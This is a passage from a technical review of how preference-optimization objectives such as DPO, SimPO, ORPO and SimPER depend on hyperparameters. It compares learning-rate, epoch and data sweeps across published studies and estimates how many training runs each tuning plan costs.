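At β = 1, ASFT practically stops lowering the probability of a rejected response once that response has become unlikely. At β = 0.1, it continues to lower it. SimPER behaves much like ASFT at β = 1, so it might also benefit from lowering these probabilities for longer. However, adding a reference model to SimPER probably has this effect, and it lowered the average scores in the ablation by Xiao and colleagues.

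### Which claims does the gain contradict?

The weak claim concerns only the formula, so a gain from β does not contradict it. The gain does contradict the idea that such an objective loses nothing in quality. Without β, ASFT lost 43 points on one task and 8 on the other, and searching over learning rates did not recover them. The best β also varied from task to task by a factor of several hundred, so no other built-in constant is likely to have been right for every task.

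The gain is weaker evidence about the strong claim, which concerns how much tuning a given result requires. The scores at β = 1 came from at most four runs each, one per learning rate, while the scores at the best β came from many times more. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not compare ORPO at β = 1 with DPO at a single default β, which is the comparison that a user limited to four runs needs. DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 over the same six combinations, so a fixed default would probably have lowered DPO's scores too. On summaries, ORPO at β = 1 took the model from 35.6% to 83.2%, which may be good enough for someone who can do only a few runs.

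The result also doesn't generalize to every objective without hyperparameters, because fixing a number does no harm if its value happens to be good. Fixing β hurt ASFT a lot and ORPO modestly, although both use the same log-odds and the same fixed β. The effect of fixing values in SimPER is still unknown.

### Eight objectives after tuning

With β in place, Gorbatovski and colleagues could search over β and the learning rate in the same way for all eight objectives, with a few exceptions. They tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and they skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because scores were already falling as the rate went down. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

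They sorted the objectives into two groups. The loss of a pairwise objective depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise objective has one term for each response and pushes on each without regard to the other. Besides ASFT, the pointwise group contains APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, three objectives that score responses against a reference model, as DPO does. These are the LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

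| Objective | Type | Llama 3B, best run | Llama 8B, best run | Llama 8B, mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
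| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

On the smaller model, the objectives scored about the same. On the larger one, every pairwise objective beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. Of the 70 ways to split the eight objectives into two groups of four, this split gave the largest difference. The same separation appeared on Mistral-7B. On mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong and need no judge model, the two groups overlapped with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise objectives averaged 31.5% to 32.8% correct and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%.

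ORPO and ASFT score responses the same way and differ only in how the loss uses the score, so the gap between their results is good evidence that the type of loss matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from AlphaPO's score, and the pairwise loss again did better, by 2.4 points on the larger Qwen model.

Their explanation is that some prompts get higher scores than others regardless of the response. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores doesn't change a pairwise loss, so training with one doesn't push the model to correct these differences between prompts. It does change a pointwise loss, so the model uses part of its capacity on a correction that doesn't help it rank responses. They tested this on tiny neural networks with artificial data. When some prompts had inflated scores, pointwise objectives were less accurate than pairwise ones in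 networks with three hidden units but caught up in networks with more than four. When no prompts had inflated scores, all objectives were equally accurate. This fits a gap that appears only at intermediate difficulty, but it is hard to tell in advance which real tasks fall in that range.

SimPER is a version of APO-Zero with a different score and no β. APO-Zero's loss is −σ(βr(y_w)) + σ(βr(y_l)), where r is the log-ratio against the reference model. Replacing r with the log-odds and setting β to 1 gives exactly SimPER's loss, because σ turns the log-odds back into p. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered much less than the type of loss. If that holds for SimPER, it should do about as well as the pointwise group, a few points below DPO and SimPO on a model of this size. The re-runs by Jang and colleagues are roughly consistent with this, but the original scores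 are not.

The comparison also suggests that the DPO baselines in both SimPER evaluations were too weak. DPO's best β was 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.005 on Mistral-7B, but the lowest value that Xiao and colleagues and Jang and colleagues list in their searches is 0.01. SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in the original SimPER table. In this comparison, it leads by 0.8 points on the larger Llama model and trails by 0.9 on the smaller one. Much of the apparent progress since DPO may come from searches that didn't test low enough values of β for DPO.

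The objectives differed in robustness as well as in their best scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted every run by the ratio of its learning rate to β and found that objectives with a reference model were generally more stable when the ratio was poorly chosen. The reference model did not affect the best score each objective could reach. Dropping both β and the reference model, as SimPER does, saves memory and a search over β, but it generally makes a poorly chosen learning rate more harmful.

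### How much SFT data do these objectives need?

The original ORPO and ASFT skipped the separate SFT stage, which was part of their appeal. To see how much that saves, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 conversations) to all 207,865. They then applied all eight objectives to each resulting model, using the hyperparameters that had worked best after SFT on the full dataset.

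With 5% to 10% of the SFT data, most objectives reached at least 95% of their full-data score. The SFT stage that ORPO and ASFT were meant to eliminate therefore needs only around 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, and ORPO scored nine points lower without it in the earlier test. The result also gives mild support for reusing hyperparameters, since the tuned values still worked after a tenfold cut in SFT data.

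With less data than that, the ranking changed. DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did best between 1% and 5%, and ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO at 3%. Because the hyperparameters stayed fixed, it is unclear whether ORPO and SimPO need more SFT data or only needed different settings for a weaker starting model.

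## How much do learning rate, epochs and data still matter?

Supervised fine-tuning has always been tuning-free in the weak sense, because its loss has no hyperparameters to tune. Developers still have to choose a learning rate, and recent sweeps show that a lot can depend on that choice.

### The learning rate when the loss has nothing to tune

The most detailed of these sweeps concern LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by freezing a model's weights and training small add-on matrices. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine of the dozens of improved versions that researchers have proposed, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on math problems after training with batches of 64, averaged over three runs. PiSSA is a variant that starts the add-on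 matrices from the largest components of the original weights.

| Learning rate | 1.1e-5 | 6.3e-5 | 2e-4 | 3.6e-4 | 6.3e-4 | 1.1e-3 | 2e-3 | 6.3e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 6.9 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| PiSSA | 11.1 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |

Only the learning rate changes within each row, and accuracy ranges from nearly zero to over 20%. PiSSA leads by 4.9 points at 6.3e-5 and trails by 4.3 at 1.1e-3, so a comparison at a single rate could favour either method. At their best rates, the two methods are 0.2 points apart. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of one another, although some needed a learning rate 18 times lower than LoRA's.

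*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports the same pattern across eight learning rates. At 1e-6, a variant called LoRA-GA beat ordinary LoRA on GSM8K by 64.1% to 52.8%. At 1e-4, where ordinary LoRA scored 75.5%, the best variant was ahead by only 0.08 points. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at one fixed learning rate, which could not have revealed this pattern.

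The same mistake is easy to make with preference objectives. If an objective without hyperparameters happens to work best at the usual learning rate, it will look more robust than one that works best at a different rate.

Classical theory gives a reason for the differences. A large step overshoots where the loss curves steeply, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the steepest curvature. Lee and colleagues found that, at the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, this curvature was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower. Curvature also depends on the model and the data, so the best learning rate changes with them even when the loss has no hyperparameters of its own.

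Batch size mattered mainly because it changed the best learning rate. For LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, the best rate rose from 2e-4 with batches of 16 to 1.1e-3 with batches of 128, while the best accuracy stayed between 20.0% and 20.5%. But at a fixed rate of 2e-4, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cut accuracy from 20.0% to 15.9%, since larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. Lee and colleagues therefore advise people with little compute to fix a small or medium batch size and search only over the learning rate. If preference training behaves the same way, someone who uses SimPER's learning rate but not its batches of 128 pairs may get much worse results.

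### Learning rates for preference objectives

One of the largest losses from a bad learning rate in preference training occurred with ORPO, an objective with almost nothing else to tune. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own right and wrong solutions to math problems. For ORPO, they kept λ at 1, which left only training hyperparameters to tune. They tested the trained models on GSM8K and on 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark.

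| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 76.1 | 48.2 |
| ORPO, learning rate 7e-7 | 76.9 | 46.8 |
| ORPO, learning rate 2e-6 | 68.4 | 48.2 |
| ORPO, learning rate 8e-6 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The model lost 30 points on GSM8K at the highest learning rate, which is the one ORPO's designers recommended. Dokmeci and colleagues suggest that large updates disrupt precise mathematical reasoning, but then the MATH score should also have fallen sharply, and it fell by only 1.8 points. The starting model may better explain the drop. ORPO was designed to replace the separate SFT stage, and a base model has much more to learn than one already trained by its developer to follow instructions.

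Changing the learning rate by a factor of two can affect whether training works. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares several objectives under the published training recipe for OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with a learning rate of 2e-6 for DPO. With SimPO, the model "did not learn" at the official rate of 1e-6 but did when the rate was doubled. KTO's rate had to stay at 1e-6 because higher values degraded training. That is half of DPO's rate, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend two to ten times DPO's rate for KTO. These results are remarks in a list of baseline settings, without scores, but they are a reason to be wary of rules of thumb for converting one objective's learning rate into another's.

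Other experiments found much less sensitivity. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 6,766 usable pairs in which annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response. They tested two variants of DPO. Both use a margin that grows with the strength of the preference and a scale fitted to each prompt. The "advantage-only" variant divides the lead by the scale and then subtracts the margin, and the "whole-residual" variant subtracts first and then divides. A reward model compared each trained model with an ordinary DPO model on 224 prompts. These are the win rates:

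| Variant and training length | 1e-6 | 2e-6 | 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-only, 1 epoch | 54.7 | 56.9 | 55.4 |
| Advantage-only, 2 epochs | 56.0 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| Whole-residual, 1 epoch | 56.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 |
| Whole-residual, 2 epochs | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

The advantage-only variant looks insensitive to learning rate and the whole-residual variant looks erratic, but 224 prompts are too few to tell whether they really differ. The standard error of each win rate is about 3.3 points, larger than the 2.5-point standard deviation across the twelve win rates. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all twelve answered the same prompts, but each model was trained only once. The results rule out a collapse anywhere in this fivefold range of learning rates, but they don't show which rate is best. The 60.3% that Khorasani and colleagues report for the whole-residual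 variant in their main comparison on this dataset is the highest of the twelve win rates, so chance probably raised it a little.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They found little difference between learning rates, even though testing on about 40,000 examples gave a standard error of only 0.15 points. The lowest rate, 5e-6, did slightly better than the others.

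The likely reason is that DPO had little room to improve the model. Accuracy was 89.87% after SFT, and the best DPO run raised it to 90.05%. A poor learning rate could therefore lose at most 0.2 points of improvement, unless it was high enough to damage the model, and the sweep evidently didn't go that high. The choice between training all the weights and training only LoRA matrices made a larger difference. DPO reached 90.05% with full training and 88.48% with LoRA.

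The range of a sweep also affects how much learning rate appears to matter. Someone who had tested LoRA on Gemma-3-1B only between 3.6e-4 and 1.1e-3 would have seen accuracy vary by less than a point. The preference experiments differ in model size, task, starting checkpoint and range all at once, so they cannot show which of these matters most. But the results that show little effect from learning rate come from narrow ranges, noisy scores or tasks with little room for improvement, and none of them is good evidence that an untested learning rate will be safe.

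SimPER's sensitivity to the learning rate is unknown, because none of these sweeps includes it and Xiao and colleagues published only its best scores. The closest substitute is ORPO with λ fixed at 1, which was very sensitive to the learning rate on one of two benchmarks. Researchers who compare preference objectives often search the learning rate separately for each. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), for example, tries the same five rates, from 3e-7 to 5e-6, for every method.

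### Epochs

Training for too long can do more damage than any of these learning rates. Dokmeci and colleagues produced their solutions in four ways, all with the model they were about to train:

- plain sampling at a high temperature,
- a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning,
- tree search, which explores several partial solutions and keeps the most promising,
- their own method, Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS), which lists five approaches to a problem and then writes a solution for each.

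They trained on between 1,097 and 1,586 pairs from each method, for five epochs in batches of 16, and tested the model after every epoch. These are scores on MATH, at the best settings for each combination:

| Data and objective | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, ORPO | 49.4 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| Tree search, DPO | 48.2 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
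| Tree search, SimPO | 50.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| DTS, SimPO | 48.8 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 48.0 |

On the tree-search data, SimPO scored highest of the three objectives after one epoch but had ruined the model after three epochs. On the DTS data, it was stable for all five epochs, though at a slightly lower learning rate. The safe number of epochs therefore seems to depend on the data as well as the objective.

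Gorbatovski and colleagues found that reference models made training more tolerant of bad settings, and the order of the three objectives on the tree-search data fits this finding. DPO has a reference model, ORPO has an SFT term that keeps the chosen responses likely, and SimPO has neither. SimPER also has neither, but its weaker push on unlikely rejected responses might prevent such a collapse. The published recipe doesn't test this because it trains for only one epoch.

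In their main results, Dokmeci and colleagues report the best epoch of each run, as measured on the test problems, which hides the collapse. They report a GSM8K score of 78.0% for SimPO on tree-search data, but the average over the five epochs is 59.7%. With the step-by-step prompt, the best epoch scored 77.6% and the average was 53.0%.

Tuning the number of epochs takes extra evaluations but no extra training, because one long run provides a checkpoint after every epoch. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs slightly from a finished short run, since the learning rate has not yet decayed. The evaluations require a held-out set and must be precise enough to distinguish one epoch from the next. Khorasani and colleagues' twelve runs include six comparisons between one and two epochs. The second epoch raised the win rate in three and lowered it in three, with changes from −4.7 to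 +7.1 points.

When more data are available, training on them is usually a better use of time than running more epochs. Feng and Yang compared the two options in a supervised test on the GPT-2 task, training for about 14 minutes in each case. Two passes over 283,000 examples reached 86.8% accuracy, while ten passes over a tenth of those examples reached 83.3%.

### Do the best settings move with the data?

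Dokmeci and colleagues ran the same 19 settings on all four datasets (76 runs), so their results directly answer this question for one model. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for DPO with β = 0.01, which was the best or tied for best β on every dataset. The model scored 76.1% before preference training.

| Learning rate | Plain sampling | Step-by-step prompt | Tree search | DTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
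| 1e-7 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| 3e-7 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| 5e-7 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 81.2 |
| 7e-7 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 80.5 |

The lowest rate, 1e-7, is best for plain sampling and tree search, and 5e-7 is best for the other two. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most differences in the first three columns could be noise, but the difference in the DTS column is too large to be. A developer who tuned DPO on the tree-search data, then switched to DTS and kept the rate at 1e-7, would gain 1.4 points over the untrained model instead of the 5.1 points possible at 5e-7.

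A learning rate of 5e-7 may be a good default, since it is within 0.8 points of the best on all four datasets in the table. SimPO's settings mattered even less on the DTS data, where all six tested settings scored between 82.5% and 83.2%. On the plainly sampled data, the same six ranged from 77.7% to 80.7%.

The choice of data and the choice of objective seem to matter about equally in Dokmeci and colleagues' results, although they conclude that data matters more. Changing the data raised SimPO's best GSM8K score by 5.6 points, from 77.6% to 83.2%. Switching from ORPO to SimPO on the DTS data raised the best score by 6.0 points, from 77.2% to 83.2%. ORPO did no better on the DTS data than with plain sampling, so the benefit of better data depended on the objective.

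Rules that set their own β are not immune to a change of data. Khorasani and colleagues ran β-DPO as a baseline and measured its win rate against ordinary DPO:

| Model and dataset | β-DPO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, HelpSteer2 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HelpSteer3 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | 8.7 |

The 8B model's responses were more than twice as long as the DPO model's, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 0.5%, compared with 16.4% for the DPO model. The value of α, which controls how strongly β reacts, was chosen by a search on HelpSteer3 itself, so borrowing settings from another dataset does not fully explain the failure.

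Khorasani and colleagues' version of the rule may explain the failure. In Wu and colleagues' published formula, β responds to the lead multiplied by β₀, but Khorasani and colleagues' formula uses the lead itself. With β₀ = 0.05, this makes their α of 0.2 equivalent to 4 in the original, where published values run from 0.4 to 1.0. β then falls to its lower limit of 0.001, a fiftieth of its starting value, when a batch's average lead is 5 below the running average. The result is therefore weak evidence against β-DPO as published, but it does show that one configuration of a self-adjusting rule can beat DPO on one dataset and ruin the model on another.

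Choosing which prompts to train on can matter more than tuning. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled several responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They turned each pair of scores into a preference probability and computed how far these probabilities lie from one half:

$$\text{PVar} = \text{average over pairs of }\left[\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^2$$

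A prompt's preference variance is 0 if all responses to it are equally good and approaches 0.25 if every pair has a clear winner. Training DPO on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

Guo and colleagues also proved that a prompt's contribution to the DPO gradient cannot exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This helps explain why prompts with very similar responses are nearly useless, but the bound is loose. Cutting the variance to an eighth only halves the bound, and a high-variance prompt can still have a small gradient. The training results are stronger evidence for the method.

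Selecting data this way requires no trial training runs, although someone has to generate and score the responses. It may also change the best learning rate and number of epochs, because a tenth of the data gives a tenth as many updates per epoch at the same batch size.

Dokmeci and colleagues did not vary two other properties of the data, label noise and the source of the responses, because they checked every solution against a known answer and took all solutions from the model in training. Khorasani and colleagues measured how reliable human labels are. On HelpSteer3 pairs where the other annotators agreed, one further annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time if their preference was weak and 100% if it was strong. Khorasani and colleagues did not test how noisier labels change the best settings.

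### Sensitivity depends on the score

Some of these experiments would support opposite conclusions with a different benchmark. On the plainly sampled data, with β = 0.01, the lowest of DPO's four learning rates was best for GSM8K and the highest was best for MATH, where it raised the score from 48.2% to 52.2%. That gain may not be real, since the standard error on MATH is about 2.2 points, but someone tuning on MATH would have chosen a learning rate seven times higher than someone tuning on GSM8K.

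Changing the test prompt can remove most of the differences between training setups. When Dokmeci and colleagues put five worked examples in the GSM8K prompt, the untrained model scored 83.9%, and at the best settings every combination of data and preference objective scored between 84.9% and 86.0%. Without the examples, those combinations scored between 77.2% and 83.2%. Much of the apparent sensitivity to data and objective may reflect how well the models handled a prompt without examples.

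Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, studied this more systematically. The experiment varied β, which an objective like SimPER doesn't have, but the problem of choosing a score is the same for a learning rate. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β, using LoRA, 200 steps and a learning rate of 5e-5. Small sets of two to four test questions measured each ability. The score is the model's average log-probability per token for the right answer minus that for a wrong one, so a positive score means that the model prefers the right answer. These are the results for Mistral-7B at eight of the values:

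| β | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.40 | −0.64 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| Arithmetic | 2.81 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.67 | 2.47 |
| Output format | 4.44 | −0.13 | −1.11 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.09 | −1.17 | −1.24 |
| Negated questions | 4.25 | 5.12 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.17 | 2.02 |
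| DPO preference margin | 1.4 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

β hardly affects arithmetic performance, but logic performance is good only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, and output format is good only at the lowest value. The preference margin, which measures how strongly the trained model favours the chosen responses, is largest at β = 0.1, where the model does badly on both logic and negated questions. GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02.

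The band for logic is less certain than the table suggests. At β = 0.006, repeating the run with five random seeds gave logic scores with a standard deviation of 0.13, about as large as the positive scores in the band. Five runs at β = 0.01 averaged 0.29, which supports a positive score there, but the band's edges could be almost anywhere nearby. The logic score also averages only three questions, and at β = 0.01 the model preferred the right answer on just one. Single runs were even less reliable on two questions about resisting false claims, where the main run at β = 0.01 scored 1.25 but the five repeated runs averaged −0.75.

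Of the other two models, Qwen-1.5-7B changed gradually as β rose. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, and its correlation with the preference margin across the 13 β values was −0.91. Choosing β by the margin would therefore have picked nearly the worst model for logic. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.27.

To check whether LLaMA-2-7B had learned too slowly, Pollanen varied its learning rate twentyfold at three values of β. The logic score was negative in all nine runs, meaning the model preferred the wrong answers on average. This doesn't establish that the model is insensitive to the learning rate, because the test doesn't show how the rate affects anything the model can do. The main sweep didn't include such a test for the other two models. Since β and the learning rate interact, some of the apparent difference between model families may come from training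 all three at a rate that suited one better than another.

Pollanen also found that training at a higher β first can affect the results at a lower one. Training Mistral-7B for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01 gave an average logic score of −0.12, compared with 0.29 for 200 steps at β = 0.01 alone. Pollanen attributes the lower score to lasting damage from the higher β. But the models trained at both values also trained for twice as long, and the tree-search runs show how much harm extra training can do. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would distinguish between the two explanations.

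## How many training runs does removing a hyperparameter save?

In a full grid search, a developer trains one model for every combination of values, so each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs. Xiao and colleagues list the values they tried for each objective, including the same four learning rates for all of them. They don't say whether they trained every combination. If they did, SimPER took 4 runs for each model and dataset, DPO took 12 and SimPO took 48.

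Run times from *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* show roughly how long those runs take on four GPUs. SLiC, an older objective in the table, has a margin δ and a weight λ on an added SFT term.

| Objective | Values searched | Runs with four learning rates | Hours per run | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | none | 4 | 6.92 | 28 |
| DPO | three of β | 12 | about 8 | 96 |
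| IPO | four of τ | 16 | – | – |
| SimPO | two of β, six of γ | 48 | 6.17 | 296 |
| SLiC | four of λ, four of δ | 64 | – | – |

The totals are only illustrative, because they combine one paper's grids with another's run times. Both papers used batches of 128 pairs and the same public code base, but different GPUs. The run times are also imprecise. SimPER and SimPO do almost the same calculations, so the 12% difference in their run times probably comes from noise or software.

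On these figures, SimPER saves nearly three days of training compared with DPO and eleven compared with SimPO. The saving over SimPO depends heavily on which paper's SimPO grid is used. Jang and colleagues list three values of β instead of two, which makes 72 runs, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* lists four, which makes 96. All three papers promote a method with less to tune than SimPO, so the researchers had little reason to look for the smallest adequate grid.

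Methods that adjust their own hyperparameters don't always save runs either. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, the grid for β-DPO has four values of α and six filter settings. With four learning rates, that makes 96 runs, compared with 12 for DPO. ε-DPO also takes 12, and RMiPO takes 4 because its three inputs stay at their defaults.

### Searching in stages

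Few developers need the full grid. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tuned its baselines in two stages. The first stage fixed the learning rate at 6e-7 and tried seven values of β for DPO, or twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The second tried the two best settings at four other learning rates each. That makes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, where full grids over the same values would take 35 and 60. The same plan would take 5 runs for an objective like SimPER, which has neither β nor γ: one at the first learning rate and four at the others.

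The first stage of this plan can reject a setting that would have done well at another learning rate. In seven of the eight DPO and SimPO searches, the final learning rate differed from the one used in the first stage. Keeping two settings gives some protection, but nobody ran the full grids to find out how much the shortcut reduced performance.

Published defaults can shorten the search further. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) gives recommended settings for its baselines, such as β = 0.1 for DPO on small and medium datasets, and β = 2.0 with γ = 1.0 for SimPO. A developer who also uses a published learning rate needs only one run, whichever objective they choose.

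| Search plan | SimPER | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Two stages | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Default objective hyperparameters, four learning rates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defaults for everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing a hyperparameter saves no runs if users would have kept its default value, so the benefit depends on how good the default is. DPO's usual β of 0.1 can be a poor choice. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, it gave an LC win rate of 8.7%, compared with 19.2% at β = 0.01. SimPO has a better rule of thumb: set γ to about half of β. Of the eight tuned settings that Meng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues published for SimPO, six have a γ/β ratio between 0.40 and 0.56. The exceptions are the two Mistral models, at 0.80 and 0.12. SimPER also relies on a default, the exponent of 1 in its formula, but its users have no published alternatives to try if that value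 doesn't suit their model.

### Adding data and epochs to the search

Data choices multiply the number of runs for every objective. With three candidate data mixtures, SimPER takes 12 runs, DPO 36 and SimPO 144. The ratios stay the same and the absolute savings grow, but SimPER now needs as many runs as DPO did with one mixture. Epochs add no runs, since one long run covers every shorter length, but training for three epochs instead of one roughly triples the compute per run.

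*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a SimPO hyperparameter search for an open model with 8 billion parameters. The search covers two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four pairs of β and γ values, or 32 runs if every combination was trained. A full four-by-four grid of β and γ values would have taken 128. SimPER would need only 8 runs to cover the same dataset sizes and learning rates, which would save three quarters of the 32.

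The learning rates in that search run from 5e-8 to 3e-7, and those of Xiao and colleagues run from 3e-7 to 1e-6, so the two ranges share only 3e-7. A developer with a new model and dataset may not know which range to use, and covering both takes seven learning rates. SimPER's four runs are therefore enough only if someone has already found roughly the right range.

### Why an unimportant hyperparameter can cost almost nothing

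Grid search wastes runs on hyperparameters that hardly affect the result. SimPO's grid doubles from 24 runs to 48 because it includes β values of both 2.0 and 2.5. If the two perform equally well, half of the runs are redundant.

Random search draws a new value of every hyperparameter for each run. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 60 runs and six hyperparameters. A grid of that size can test only about two values of each hyperparameter, while random search tests 60. If only the learning rate matters, varying the other five hyperparameters requires no extra runs.

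*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out the calculation. If a random setting has probability p of being good, the probability that K settings all miss is (1 − p)^K. To have a 95% chance of at least one good setting, a developer needs

$$K \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

Suppose good values cover half of the search range for each hyperparameter that matters. With m such hyperparameters, p is (1/2)^m. Hyperparameters that don't matter leave p unchanged. The table also shows the result when good values cover a quarter of each range.

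| Hyperparameters that matter | Runs if half of each range is good | Runs if a quarter is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 47 |
| 3 | 23 | 191 |

If half of each hyperparameter's range is good, SimPER needs 5 runs to tune its learning rate, and DPO needs 11 to tune its learning rate and β. SimPO also needs 11 if its β doesn't matter, or 23 if it does. DPO and SimPO therefore need about two to five times as many runs as SimPER, much less than the twelvefold difference between the full grids for SimPO and SimPER.

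The saving disappears if removing β makes the good range of learning rates half as wide. The probability of a good setting is then one quarter with or without β, and both objectives need 11 runs. No published sweep shows how wide SimPER's good range is, so the number of runs it saves is unknown.

For a single hyperparameter, an evenly spaced grid is more efficient than random search, because random draws often land close together. SimPER's users therefore lose nothing by trying four fixed learning rates. SimPO's users can gain more from switching to random search because they have several hyperparameters to tune.

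### Cheaper runs and extra training

An objective can also save time by making each run shorter. DPO's estimated total tuning time is 3.5 times SimPER's. A factor of 3 comes from SimPER's smaller grid, and the other factor of about 1.2 comes from its shorter runs, mostly because it has no reference model. SimPO's runs are also shorter than DPO's, but its grid is no smaller. According to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, dropping the reference model also cuts peak memory use from 82% of the GPU's capacity to 62%, which could allow larger batches or longer responses.

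DPO can save much of this time too. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities for the training responses are the same at every β and learning rate. A developer can calculate them once and reuse them for the whole sweep. If DPO runs then took as long as SimPO runs, the 12-run search would take about 74 hours instead of 96.

Other methods require fewer runs, but each run takes more compute. IRPO replaces SimPO's γ with the output of a discriminator, which the developer must also train. Jang and colleagues multiplied the time per run by the number of objective settings, leaving out learning rates. Their table includes α-DPO, a variant of SimPO whose margin depends partly on a reference model.

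| Method | Objective settings | Hours per run | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| IRPO | 3 | 3.7 | 11 |
| SimPO | 18 | 1.5 | 27 |
| α-DPO | 24 | 2.0 | 48 |

With four learning rates, every total would be four times as large. Tuning IRPO takes less than half as long as running SimPO's full grid but nearly twice as long as tuning DPO, although Jang and colleagues describe its tuning complexity as equal to DPO's. The comparison with SimPO assumes a search over all 18 settings. A developer who tried only seven would spend less time on SimPO than on IRPO.

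IRPO could take less time than the table shows. The discriminator's loss doesn't contain β, so a developer who trains it beforehand, as Jang and colleagues did for their Mistral models, could use the same discriminator for all three β values. If each main run then took as long as a SimPO run, the total would fall to about 7 hours, close to DPO's 6.

*Pre-DPO* adds a training run without adding a hyperparameter to the objective. Pan and colleagues first train a model with DPO or SimPO, then return to the starting model and train it again with DPO, using the first result as the reference model. This beat two epochs of ordinary DPO, which used about as much compute, by 1.5 points of LC win rate on Llama-3.2-3B-Base and 4.1 on the Instruct version. But both stages need tuning. A two-stage search for each would take 30 runs if the first model comes from DPO and 35 if it comes from SimPO.

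### Tuning on a smaller model

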